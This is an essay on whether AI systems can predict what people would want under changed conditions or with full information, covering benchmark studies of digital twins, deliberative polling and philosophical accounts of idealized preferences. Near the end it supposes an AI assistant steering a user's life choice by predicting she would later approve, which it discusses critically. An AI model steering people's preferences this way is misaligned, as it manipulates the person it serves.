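*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of prediction on the same people. In a questionnaire about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what people may build where), participants rated their position from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for imagined conditions, such as camera operators keeping footage for only two days and checking it only after a problem. A chatbot also interviewed them about their reasons, in 8 to 20 exchanges. Of more than 120 participants, 54 passed the study's quality checks.

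Language models then read a person's interview. In the first task, with 356 items, they had to infer what the person currently thought, such as whether more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. In the second, with 1,386 items, they had to predict the person's ratings under the new conditions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the ten-point scale or one point on the five-point scale. This is generous, since a model that always answers 3 out of 5 is marked correct whenever the person says 2, 3 or 4.

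| Method | Current views | Views under new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% |
| Always the most common answer | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| Best system tested | 77.56% | 68.61% |
| People's own answers 14 days later | 84.84% | 85.66% |

In predicting people's current views, the best system closed about 60 per cent of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. In predicting views under new conditions, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed less than 40 per cent. GPT-5-mini and three Qwen models beat the most common answer by less than one point.

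The 85.66 per cent figure comes from only 13 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 81 to 90 per cent. Even the low end is well above the best model's score. Developers have released much stronger models since, which may have narrowed the gap.

More interview material barely helped the models predict change. When Li and colleagues gave them the whole interview instead of five exchanges, accuracy on current views rose by 5.2 points, though this could be chance. Accuracy on new conditions changed by no more than one point. In each topic, the full interview gave the single best predictions for only 2 of the 54 participants. People often mentioned their decisive reasons early, and removing or moving those passages hurt predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text.

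GPT-4o predicted better when it had a participant's own interview and survey answers. Its predictions for new conditions were then right 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent with demographics alone and 39.3 per cent with somebody else's interview. Both of the lower scores are worse than random guessing, so part of the improvement came from GPT-4o no longer doing worse than chance.

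In another test, GPT-4o predicted a person's answers on one topic from their interview about a different one. Its accuracy on current views fell from 74.7 to 58.6 per cent, and on views under new conditions from 63.1 to 44.6 per cent, almost as low as random guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic and don't form a consistent picture of how the person reasons. That may be right, but the test didn't show whether a human reading the same interview would do any better. Ruth's reasons for opposing cameras may have little to do with where she wants new flats.

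The models' most common mistake was to misjudge whether a view would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49 per cent of the time, though it predicted the direction of a change correctly 89 per cent of the time. It usually erred by predicting no change when there was one. An assistant that made this error would tend to keep acting on a person's old views after the reasons for them no longer applied.

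Participants also had to imagine the new rule on camera footage and report how they expected to feel about it. They may have been wrong, like the women who imagined the harassing interview. Even a model that scored 100 per cent would only predict what people say about hypothetical conditions, and might not predict how they would react to real ones.

### Reproducing the effect of an experiment

Randomised experiments give a firmer standard because people in each group respond to the condition they are given and don't have to predict how a change would affect them. Researchers can run the same experiment on simulated people and see whether the change has the same effect.

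*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their digital twins on 16 well-known experiments on judgement and choice. Eleven of the experiments compared separate groups. Ten of those gave the expected result in people, and the twins reproduced six of the ten. The twins also matched people in two of the five experiments that didn't use separate groups, for about half of the results overall.

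The twins often failed because their answers were more sensible or better informed than people's. In one question, a flu kills 10 per cent of the people who catch it, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 per cent of those who take it. About 45 per cent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 per cent of the twins. In another, people saw a high or low number before estimating how many African countries are in the United Nations, and that number influenced their estimates. It had no effect on the twins, 98.8 per cent of whom gave the correct answer, 54. This makes it hard to predict choices in any counterfactual where the person has less information than the model. To predict what Nora would choose without the hospital's information, a language model has to ignore what it has learned about knee replacements.

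Famous experiments are also a weak test, because a model may have learned the published results in training. Researchers have long known, for example, that people tend to stick with the default option. In Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, the default strongly influenced the twins but not the human participants on a classic question about organ donation. On a less familiar question about green electricity, it influenced only the humans. Earlier research had also found that prompting people to think about accuracy makes them better at sharing true headlines rather than false ones. When Peng and colleagues tried this on 1,003 people with new entertainment headlines, it made no detectable difference, yet the twins responded as the earlier research would predict.

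Even when the twins changed in the right direction, they sometimes changed too much. Writing about a time when someone had helped them raised people's gratitude by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale, and the twins' by 1.33. People who wrote about losing control of a situation felt 0.32 points less in control than those who wrote about being in control. For the twins, the difference was 1.00 points.

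People who use twins may find it hard to guess where the twins will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly academics, managers and students, to forecast five of the treatment effects, including those of the gratitude exercise and the green electricity default. The effect on humans fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the average forecast all five times, but the effect on the twins did so only twice.

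A model may also infer more from a changed condition than the experimenter intended. In the Twin-2K-500 pricing study, the twins bought less as prices rose, as people do, but this pattern broke down when a product was free. If a model infers from a higher price that the coffee is better, it no longer predicts what Ruth would do if only the price changed.

Ye and colleagues trained Chiron partly to get the size of experimental effects right. Psychologists often measure this with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the averages differ by half a point and the spread is one point, d is 0.5. Language models tend to make simulated people too alike, which inflates d. If the spread shrinks to a tenth of a point, the same half-point difference gives a d of 5.

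On 25 effects from studies outside its training data, Chiron's estimates of the effect size d were off by 0.22 on average, while those of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were off by 1.25 to 3.90. Chiron also got the direction right for 90.5 per cent of 42 effects, compared with 83.3 per cent for the best of the other models. This is a big improvement, but psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 a small effect, so Chiron's average error is as large as some of the effects that researchers look for.

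Chiron had no clear advantage in predicting whether a difference would be statistically significant. Its predictions matched the human result in 34 of 53 tests, compared with 31 to 36 for the other models. It correctly predicted no significant effect in 14 cases, while the others did so in at most five, but it also missed more of the significant effects that people showed.

In these simulations, Chiron received the same prompt for every participant in a condition, so their answers differed only through random sampling. Chiron can therefore predict how much the average answer will change between conditions without modeling how any particular person's answer would change.

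Even when a simulation follows individuals, a correct average doesn't show who would have changed their choice, as in Nora's trial. If we shuffled the names on a set of digital twins, their average response to a higher price would stay the same, but Ruth's twin might now switch to tea when Ruth wouldn't.

### What would people think if they knew more?

Political scientists have spent decades studying what the public would think if it were better informed. Some have used survey data to simulate the answer, and others have given a sample of people more information and asked for their views again.

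The political scientist Scott Althaus used simulation. Surveys often record people's opinions together with their background and their score on a short quiz about politics. In simplified form, the method fits an equation such as

support = a + b·K + c·X + d·K·X

K is the quiz score and X is a characteristic such as income. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. We then give everyone the highest value of K, leave X unchanged and average the predictions. Suppose 30 per cent of tenants with low scores and 50 per cent of those with high scores support a property tax. The simulation predicts that 50 per cent of the low scorers would support it if they knew more.

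In 1998, Althaus reported that the simulated opinion of a fully informed American public could differ significantly from surveyed opinion. Larry Bartels had applied a similar method to the presidential elections of 1972 to 1992. He estimated that individual voters' chances of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points, on average, from what they would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did about five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

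The simulation assumes that people with low scores would come to think like high scorers with the same background. But people who follow politics may differ from those who don't in ways the survey doesn't record, and some may have read up on an issue because they already felt strongly about it. The same problem arises with reward models when doctors and patients ask a chatbot different questions.

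In 2001, Martin Gilens tested the effect of information more directly with a randomised experiment. He told some Americans specific facts, such as that the crime rate had been falling or that foreign aid takes up a very small part of the federal budget. These facts changed people's opinions about policy in ways that measures of general political knowledge hadn't captured. People with the most general knowledge changed their opinions the most. A simulation based on a general quiz treats these people as already informed and hardly changes their opinions, so it would have missed the largest effects.

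A deliberative poll, James Fishkin's method, goes further by giving people both information and time to discuss it. Organisers survey a random sample of people, invite them to a weekend of briefings, small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then survey them again. In eight such polls for Texas electricity companies in the late 1990s, the average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters and put the same questions to a control group who did not attend. The participants' policy views became much less polarised by party.

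The control group makes it hard to dismiss these changes as ordinary drift. But besides receiving information, participants meet strangers from other backgrounds and may want to seem reasonable in front of them, and the organisers choose the briefing materials. The Texas participants were also saying what they would pay, which people tend to overstate. There is some evidence that information matters more than discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported in 2003 that members of an Australian citizens' jury changed their attitudes more while learning about the issue than during the formal debate, although that was a single small group.

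So "better informed" means something different in each method. The simulation estimates what people would think if they resembled today's well-informed citizens, while a deliberative poll shows what they think after one particular weekend. We could run the simulation on the participants' first survey and compare its predictions with their answers to the second. If they didn't match, the simulation might have failed, or the weekend might have changed people's views for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

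### Checking a counterfactual prediction

An AI's developers can make a much stronger case for its counterfactual predictions if they record them before the circumstances change. Suppose Ruth's café plans to double its prices. The AI estimates how likely each customer is to place each possible order at the old and new prices, and someone else keeps the predictions sealed. The café then tosses a coin for each customer to decide which price they pay. Nobody can adjust the predictions afterwards, and the AI can't have seen the results in training because they don't exist yet.

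We would have to give the customers who changed their order a separate score, because a program that always predicts the usual drink could do well overall while being wrong about everyone who responds to the price. HugAgent's results suggest that language models are prone to this kind of error.

Laudy's Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework sets out five levels of checks for a simulator. In the café, they would look like this:

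| Level | What we check |
|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the simulated orders at each price have the same overall spread as the real ones |
| 1 | Whether this also holds within groups, such as students and pensioners |
| 2 | Whether each customer's simulated order matches the real one at the price they paid |
| 3 | Whether the simulated average effect of the price matches the effect in a randomised trial |
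| 4 | Whether the simulator passes stress tests, such as predicting no effect when nothing has changed |

A simulator that passes Level 2 is accurate about individuals, but only at the price each of them paid. To trust its predictions for the other price, we must assume it works about as well there. Laudy puts the error in the unobserved condition at no more than ε + δ, where ε is the error we can measure and δ is an allowance for extrapolation. The allowance can be small when the two conditions are similar and we have tested the simulator on people in both, but it may need to be large when one condition is new or affects people through a different mechanism. Laudy warns that a simulator could predict every observed outcome perfectly and still be completely wrong about the alternatives. According to the same paper, no simulator based on a language model has yet passed all of these checks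 for a specific question.

A simulator that passed all these tests might still be wrong about which people would have chosen differently. Laudy proves that observable data can validate average effects, for everyone or for a group, but not the relationship between each person's two potential outcomes. So any claim that Ruth's order depends on the price rests partly on an assumption.

Crossover designs are the closest researchers can get to observing both outcomes. Each person experiences both conditions at different times, in random order, and Laudy suggests checking whether their two real responses are related in the way the simulator assumes. This evidence is indirect, because people also change their choices for no apparent reason. If Ruth has tea on some mornings whatever a cappuccino costs, a single comparison between the old price and the new one could easily make her look sensitive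 to a price she ignores. The café would also need to compare pairs of mornings at the same price, to see how often orders change when the price doesn't.

If the café alternated its prices for several months, it could estimate Ruth's chance of ordering tea at each price, provided that her habits stayed the same and one week's price didn't affect the next week's order. That would be enough for a graded claim of the kind Hájek allows, such as a 60 per cent chance that she would have ordered tea. Nora's decision can't be repeated in this way, because a knee replacement can't be undone and she can't forget what the hospital has told her. To predict what she would have chosen, an AI has to rely on other patients' decisions and assume that she resembles them.

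## Can anyone know what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want?

We can find out what Nora would have chosen with the hospital's information by looking at patients who received it. We can't do the same for what she would choose with complete information and perfect reasoning, because no patient has ever had either. Full-information accounts define what is good for Nora by what this fully informed and rational version of her would want, and proposals for extrapolated volition would have an AI work out something similar. Philosophers who weren't thinking about AI raised most of the objections to these accounts, but many also apply to an AI.

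### Why use an idealized version at all?

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever a person wants is good for her. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) retraces how philosophers moved away from it. Someone may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so philosophers added the requirement that she know the facts about it. She must also know the alternatives, be able to understand what she learns, know what each option would be like to live through, and reason properly about how to get what she wants. Each requirement is sensible, but someone who met all of them would be very unlike a real person.

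Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is the closest to something a real person could do. Suppose a man hates dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he repeatedly and vividly pictures how most dogs behave, the hatred may fade, in which case Brandt would call it irrational. Brandt counted a desire as irrational only if the therapy would *actually* weaken it, not merely if we can conceive of it doing so. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* calls this "no distinction at all", because both are hypothetical for someone who never has the therapy. But the two do seem different, since we can conceive of a dropped wine glass bouncing and still know that it would break. However, we know this about glasses because many have fallen, whereas hardly anyone has gone through Brandt's therapy, so we have much less evidence of what it would do.

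In 2005, the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should prefer idealized desires to real ones. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time it should show. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies with the example of testing which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They can see that these steps help without already knowing her favourite, because the steps give her a more accurate idea of what each flavour is like. Sobel thinks idealizing does the same for larger choices. If Nora wants an operation only because she misunderstands it, she doesn't really want that operation as it is.

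This is a good reason to correct people's beliefs about their options, but AI designers usually hope to do more. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists eight cases in which idealizing seems attractive, and only one is a straightforward mistake about the facts. In that case, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. In another case, Giovanni thinks that nobody should let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit with money that could have saved a child far away, and that the two choices are morally alike. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but he can't work out which from facts about suits or children.

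### Advice from someone with different needs

In 1978, the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake he called the conditional fallacy, which is to explain a fact about someone by what would happen under some condition, and overlook that the condition would change the fact. The case of Brother Fox raised a puzzle of this kind, because he would have to be conscious in order to consent. Michael Smith took another example from Gary Watson, in which a man has lost so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A perfectly rational version of him would feel no such urge and would walk over to shake hands, but if the real man walked over, he might hit his opponent.

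The usual solution, from Railton, is to ask what the idealized man would want the real one to do in his present state. The answer is probably to smile from a distance and leave. This makes the idealized person an advisor instead of an example to copy.

An advisor needs some standard for adapting his own wants to someone else's situation, and Shemmer argues that Railton doesn't supply one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this shows what is good for John rather than for the neighbour. An advisor who has learned to love fine wine might not recommend it to his real self, who wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. But telling him to recommend whatever his real self would enjoy relies on the idea of well-being that the theory was meant to explain. Requiring him to be benevolent is circular in the same way. Shemmer also imagines an advisor who undergoes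 a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't require. The advisor now wants his real self to convert too, even though his real self has no good reason to.

Circularity is less of a problem for engineers than for philosophers, because an AI's designers could tell it to simulate an advisor who cares about Nora's health and independence. But part of the advice would then come from the designers' view of what is good for people, and improving the simulation would not show whether that view is right.

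### One mind and many lives

Sobel raised a different difficulty in 1994. He argued that the idealized person may need to know firsthand what two lives are like to compare them properly. He considered two ways the person could get this knowledge.

In the serial version, she lives one life after another and remembers them all. But what a life is like can depend on what the person hasn't experienced. In Sobel's example, once she remembers a kiss from one life, she can't experience a first kiss in another. She would have the same trouble with a childhood in a closed religious community, which feels the way it does partly because the children don't know about the alternatives.

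In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, so a first kiss can feel like one in every life. But she still has to compare the lives from some point of view, and remembering a life is different from living it. After remembering life as a film star, she may find her life as a contented villager dull, although it never seemed dull at the time. If we instead use the judgements she made during each life, they may conflict, because she may have preferred whichever life she was living.

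The online post *Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. In a 2006 thesis, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time and using a points system to settle ties and contradictions, which should produce an accurate, if not perfectly precise, ranking. Anton Tupa, in another thesis from that year, doubted that we must know what a life feels like to evaluate it. The post itself rejects the demand that the ideal judge never make a mistake, because every moral theory would fail that standard. One commenter suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others life B, the two lives may not be comparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

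These replies help an AI, which doesn't have to live any of the lives. It only has to predict a judgement, and the prediction can be imperfect. But for very different lives there may be no single judgement to predict, because the serial and amnesia versions of the same woman could disagree. Sobel didn't think his own argument was fatal, and in 2009 he still considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being.

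### Would the advisor still be the same person?

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people may have no reason to care what their fully informed selves want. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self must be able to empathize with her friends to understand how this makes them feel. If she has little empathy herself, she may be as unmoved by what that self wants as a person who hates chocolate would be if an imaginary chocolate-loving self wanted her to order the pie.

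Rosati also doubted that such an advisor is possible. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and only a different sort can fully appreciate a life of determined insensitivity. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows that the advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and that whether real people would care about the advice is an empirical question. Shemmer reports that Rosati didn't insist that the advisor be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advice could still have authority if it addressed the concerns that made someone want a better-informed view. Rosati also worries that people have ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority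 of our fully informed judgments*, answers by counting those ideals among the motives.

We could also require the advisor to know less. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an advisor who knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing. This seems the most useful suggestion for an AI, because we could get closer to such an advisor by teaching the real person. But it is unclear how much teaching we should imagine, since Nora could learn what is in a leaflet and perhaps even become a surgeon.

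Without a limit, the advisor becomes very strange. Carlsmith says that nobody with a human brain could hold full information, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complex patterns. They compute something galaxy Joe can't explain, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious. The real Joe could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but he still doesn't know whether to believe the warning. An AI that perfectly predicted galaxy Joe's wishes wouldn't remove that doubt.

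### The same facts in different forms

Brandt asked people to represent the relevant facts vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that different ways of representing the same facts can affect our desires differently. A surgeon could give Nora a table of complication rates, show her a film of the operation or introduce her to a patient who can walk again. All three may be accurate, yet she may want surgery after one and not after another.

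Giving Nora all of the representations doesn't settle the matter, since their order and the time she spends on each could still influence her. A better reply, suggested by Sobel's ice-cream test, is to prefer the representation that most resembles what the option is really like. This works well for the pain after surgery, because Nora will feel it and can say later whether the description was accurate. But it works badly for a 1 in 200 chance of a serious complication, because she will either have the complication or not, and neither experience resembles a 1 in 200 chance.

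The reply also helps little when the choice isn't about the chooser's own experiences. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 would save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would donate the money. But he could also imagine the piano more vividly, and the facts don't determine how vividly he should imagine each.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

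Economists face a practical version of this problem when they measure how bad an illness is for patients. One method is to ask patients what risk of death they would accept for a cure. But people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, and losses more weight than gains. In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed correcting patients' answers for these tendencies to estimate what they would have said if they had followed the standard theory of rational choice.

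In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach, which they called preference purification. They argued that it treats a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that causes errors, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. One of their examples is a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is displayed prominently. Suppose Ruth takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front, and then gains perfect memory, attention, logic and willpower. If seeing cake first makes her feel like cake, she hasn't got any fact wrong or reasoned badly, so removing her errors doesn't show which she really prefers.

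*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes evidence that the brain has several systems for valuing things, including one that plans ahead towards goals and an older one that repeats whatever worked before. Muehlhauser and Helm speculate that the inner agent might be in the planning system, which may contain something like a "hidden" utility function, a consistent set of values that the other systems prevent us from following. If so, researchers might be able to read a person's values from that system even though her choices are inconsistent.

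That is a testable idea, but the ability to plan doesn't make someone's goals consistent. Ruth can plan carefully to get cake on one day and fruit on the next. Muehlhauser and Helm also report that the brain seems to encode value relative to a changing reference point, such as what a person is looking at or believes she owns. The planning system may encode value the same way.

In a 2016 reply to Infante and colleagues, Daniel Hausman argued that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. He is surely right about some mistakes. If Nora reads a 1 per cent risk as 10 per cent, we can correct her without assuming that all her other preferences are consistent.

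Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already shown in 2009 how to judge what is better for people whose choices are inconsistent. In simplified form, their rule is

x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available

The rule ranks one option above another only if the person would choose it in every situation we count, however the options are displayed. If Ruth always takes cake or fruit over a stale sandwich, both are better for her than the sandwich. If she sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, the rule doesn't rank those two. We can leave out choices in which she misunderstood the options, such as when she mistook a carrot cake for a chocolate one. The rankings the rule gives are reliable, but it gives fewer of them as we count more situations.

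Bernheim and Rangel's rule suits an AI that can work with gaps in a person's ranking of options. Infante and colleagues' objection is stronger against proposals that need a complete ranking, such as a utility function for a superintelligence. A designer could fill the gaps by declaring some of Ruth's choices to be errors, but couldn't tell which ones are errors from her behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann illustrated with their chess player.

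### Where reflection would end

An AI that extrapolates a person's volition has to imagine her changing over time, and the order of events may affect the result. Carlsmith points out that someone who reads a certain novel or has a certain experience early on may end up with quite different values from someone who comes to it late, even if both eventually read and experience everything. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, but an AI could simulate a sample of them and see how often the person reaches the same view. If she rejects cruelty to animals after 98 per cent of the simulated orders, we can fairly call that her considered view. Where half the orders lead her to one career and half to another, there is no single answer to know.

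We would also have to decide which changes count as reflection. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a novel would turn her into an egoist, as it does most of its readers, even though it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. Even if she or an AI predicted exactly what she would think after reading it, she could still wonder whether the book would enlighten her or brainwash her.

A person could use her present views to decide whether her idealized self should have read a particular novel. But those views may conflict, as they do for a woman who wants her colleague to suffer and also wants not to want it. Kanwal and Tran make a related point about AI: when preferences have several layers, it is unclear which should have authority. She could instead ask what her idealized self would say about the novel, but we would first have to decide whether that self has read it. The idealized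 self's approval of the process that produced it isn't enough, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could be very glad it happened.

Idealization also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith asks why we should use what ten copies of a person would conclude after a thousand years of discussion, rather than using a hundred copies or a billion years. These procedures might all reach the same conclusions. Even if they don't, he expects some agreement. For example, few of his idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible.

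Yudkowsky anticipated much of this in 2004. He saw that Fred, the hunter-gatherer, might answer differently depending on how he was educated, and that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable end points or to the same one. He therefore proposed that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. Majority support isn't enough, because a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. If the results are too chaotic, the AI should ask its programmers or shut down safely.

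Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky says he no longer wants to build this safeguard, his rules about agreement and influence, into the AI's starting design unless the rules leave room for large improvements, because they could make a poor design too hard to change.

If an AI acts only on what people agree on, it protects them from some bad extrapolations, but it might have little to do. The online post *CEV* argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, yet each might find the other's ideal world unbearable. The post suggests finding what people agree on first and extrapolating afterwards. One commenter replies that the AI should imagine these people living in concrete situations and knowing what the AI knows, which would remove much of the influence of abstract ideology. Another expects them to learn to compromise.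 Nobody in the discussion offers evidence about how large either effect would be.

Muehlhauser and Helm also hope for some convergence. They suggest that the desires of a Christian and a Muslim might become more alike if both learned that their gods don't exist. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, are much more sceptical. They describe an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the often unstated assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They say that extrapolated volition treats disagreement as a kind of error. They argue that education and time to think haven't ended disputes about fairness, such as whether to divide things equally, by need or by effort. They would rather design AI to help people live together despite such disagreements. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise don't assume that human flourishing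 has one coherent end point.

The evidence doesn't settle who is right. People with more education are still far from fully informed, so their disagreements don't show that ideal reasoners would disagree. Fishkin's deliberative polls sometimes brought people closer together, but the participants spent only one weekend with the same briefing materials. One person's reflections might also converge even if different people's don't. In that case, an AI assisting one person might have a clear target even if an AI acting for all of humanity did not.

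Agreement between simulations is also weak evidence of convergence. Language models tend to make simulated people too alike, so a thousand simulated Ruths may all reach the same conclusion more because of the model than because of Ruth.

### What a predictor would need for easy and hard cases

In the diamond example, Fred's goal is clear and he lacks one fact. For cases like this, we could train an AI on what many people had said they wanted and what they chose after learning a fact. We could test it by recording its predictions for a new group, telling a random half of them the missing fact, and seeing what they choose. *Position* similarly argues that extrapolated volition as a whole requires solving the entire extrapolation problem, but that accuracy and competence, which "knew more" and "thought faster" presuppose, can already be checked against facts outside anyone's mind.

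Nora's decision is harder because she may have to weigh relief from pain against her fear of hospitals. An AI would need records of patients who spent weeks thinking about similar decisions, including how their views changed as well as their final choices. We could test whether it can predict what views new patients will reach before they start deliberating. We could also measure how much the process matters by randomly varying the order and form of the information. Suppose 60 per cent choose surgery after reading about the benefits first, and 45 per cent after reading about the risks first. As in the trial of the hospital's information, the difference between the averages is a minimum, so the order decides the choice of at least 15 per cent of patients. For those patients, an AI that reports a single "informed preference" leaves out the order of information that produces it.

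We could study which belief people give up after long discussion when they have Giovanni's conflicting beliefs about suits and drowning children. This would help an AI predict what Giovanni will do, and he could accept or reject the prediction himself. It wouldn't show that he had resolved the conflict correctly, because on a full-information account an answer is correct only because the process we choose to count as ideal produces it.

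There are no records of galaxy Joe, or of a Nora who has lived every possible life. An AI could be tested on people who have learned a little more, and then a little more again, but success on those small steps would be weaker and weaker evidence about longer ones. Several AI systems might agree about what galaxy Joe would want, but if they had learned from the same human writing, they could share the same mistake, and no one could check their answer by asking him.

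## What if the circumstances, or the AI, would change what the person wants?

Galaxy Joe will never exist, but real people's preferences can change greatly when they have children, convert to a religion, go to prison or develop dementia. Many people have been through these changes, so an AI has records it can use to predict what someone would want afterwards. It would still have to choose between acting on the preferences she has now and the ones she would have later.

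### What only experience can teach

The philosopher L. A. Paul examined such changes in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where her main example is having a first child. She argues that becoming a parent teaches people what parenthood is like, which they can't learn any other way, and also changes their core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* calls the first kind of change epistemic and the second personal.

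An experience can teach someone something new without changing who they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit. When you first taste it, you learn what it is like and how much you value it, but you presumably remain much the same person. In an interview on tim.blog (2025), Paul similarly said that you can hear all about red and still find there is more to it when you see it.

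Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to have a child and asks her AI assistant if she would be happy as a mother. If Paul's claim about knowledge is right, Ruth's own opinion is weak evidence, because she doesn't know what being a mother is like. The assistant has never been a parent either, but this may not matter, just as a shopkeeper with no sense of smell could still learn from sales records which perfume each customer will like.

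The change in preferences causes a problem that better forecasting can't remove. Ruth now treasures her free evenings. The assistant may correctly predict that after a year of motherhood she would hardly miss them, but then it has two accurate, conflicting descriptions of what she wants. Fully informing her first, as full-information accounts require, wouldn't avoid the conflict. If she can learn what motherhood is like only by becoming a mother, informing her would also change her preferences.

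### Learning from people who made the change

Elizabeth Harman argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) that a woman who can't imagine parenthood can still decide rationally, by relying on what others say about its value. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't put into words. You would have every reason to look, even without knowing what you would see. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they add that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that this resemblance often tells us enough to estimate how likely we are to enjoy the new ones.

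Parents' reactions vary much more than reactions to the box. In a hypothetical example from Sarah Moss, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of the people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who plans to decline one shouldn't expect a 50 per cent chance of finding childbirth miraculous. Other traits could matter just as much, and she may not know which ones or whether she has them. Paul similarly objects that data about large groups don't show how one person will respond.

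Digital twins have the same weakness, but here we can measure how serious it is. According to the Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth. An AI could use surveys like these to predict how each parent's priorities will change, and researchers could check the predictions a year later.

The results would cover only people who had children, and Ruth is inclined not to. Researchers can't assign parenthood at random. Fertility treatment comes closest, because luck partly determines whether it works. But everyone in treatment wants a child, and those whose treatment fails are disappointed in a way Ruth wouldn't be.

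In *Transformative Choice* (2015), Paul's main answer to her critics is that someone who relies on other people's ratings isn't choosing on the basis of what the life would be like for her. Paul says a decision this personal should rest on values the person assigns herself. This answer doesn't depend on the quality of the data. It may be a good reason for Ruth not to hand the decision to her assistant, but it gives us no reason to think the assistant's forecast is wrong.

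### Which Ruth should the AI listen to?

Suppose the assistant has correctly predicted how Ruth would rate each life out of 10, both now and in ten years' time.

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 4 | 7 |
| Later, if she has a child | 9 | 3 |
| Later, if she doesn't | 4 | 8 |

Whether or not she has a child, she will be glad of her choice. The assistant could therefore steer her either way and truthfully say that she would thank it later. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses the limits of this "you'll be glad I did it" reasoning when we decide for somebody else.

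Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss a test of this sort in *"As Judged by Themselves"* (2019). It applies to nudges, which steer people towards an option but leave them free to refuse it. As Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) summarise the test in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. Both ways of steering Ruth would pass. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass by manipulating the person's preferences, and proposes requiring her approval both before and after it. On the ratings in the table, only steering Ruth away from having a child would then pass. The stricter test protects her from manipulation but also rules out any change she would welcome only after it happened.

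Pettigrew doesn't apply his test to the ratings of a single moment, though. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. If Ruth's present ratings get weight w and her later ones get 1 − w, then

having a child = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

not having a child = 7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w

Having a child scores higher than not having one if w is below one quarter, and lower if w is above it. The assistant can predict every number in the table and still not know what w should be. Asking experienced parents doesn't solve this, because they would answer with the preferences that parenthood gave them.

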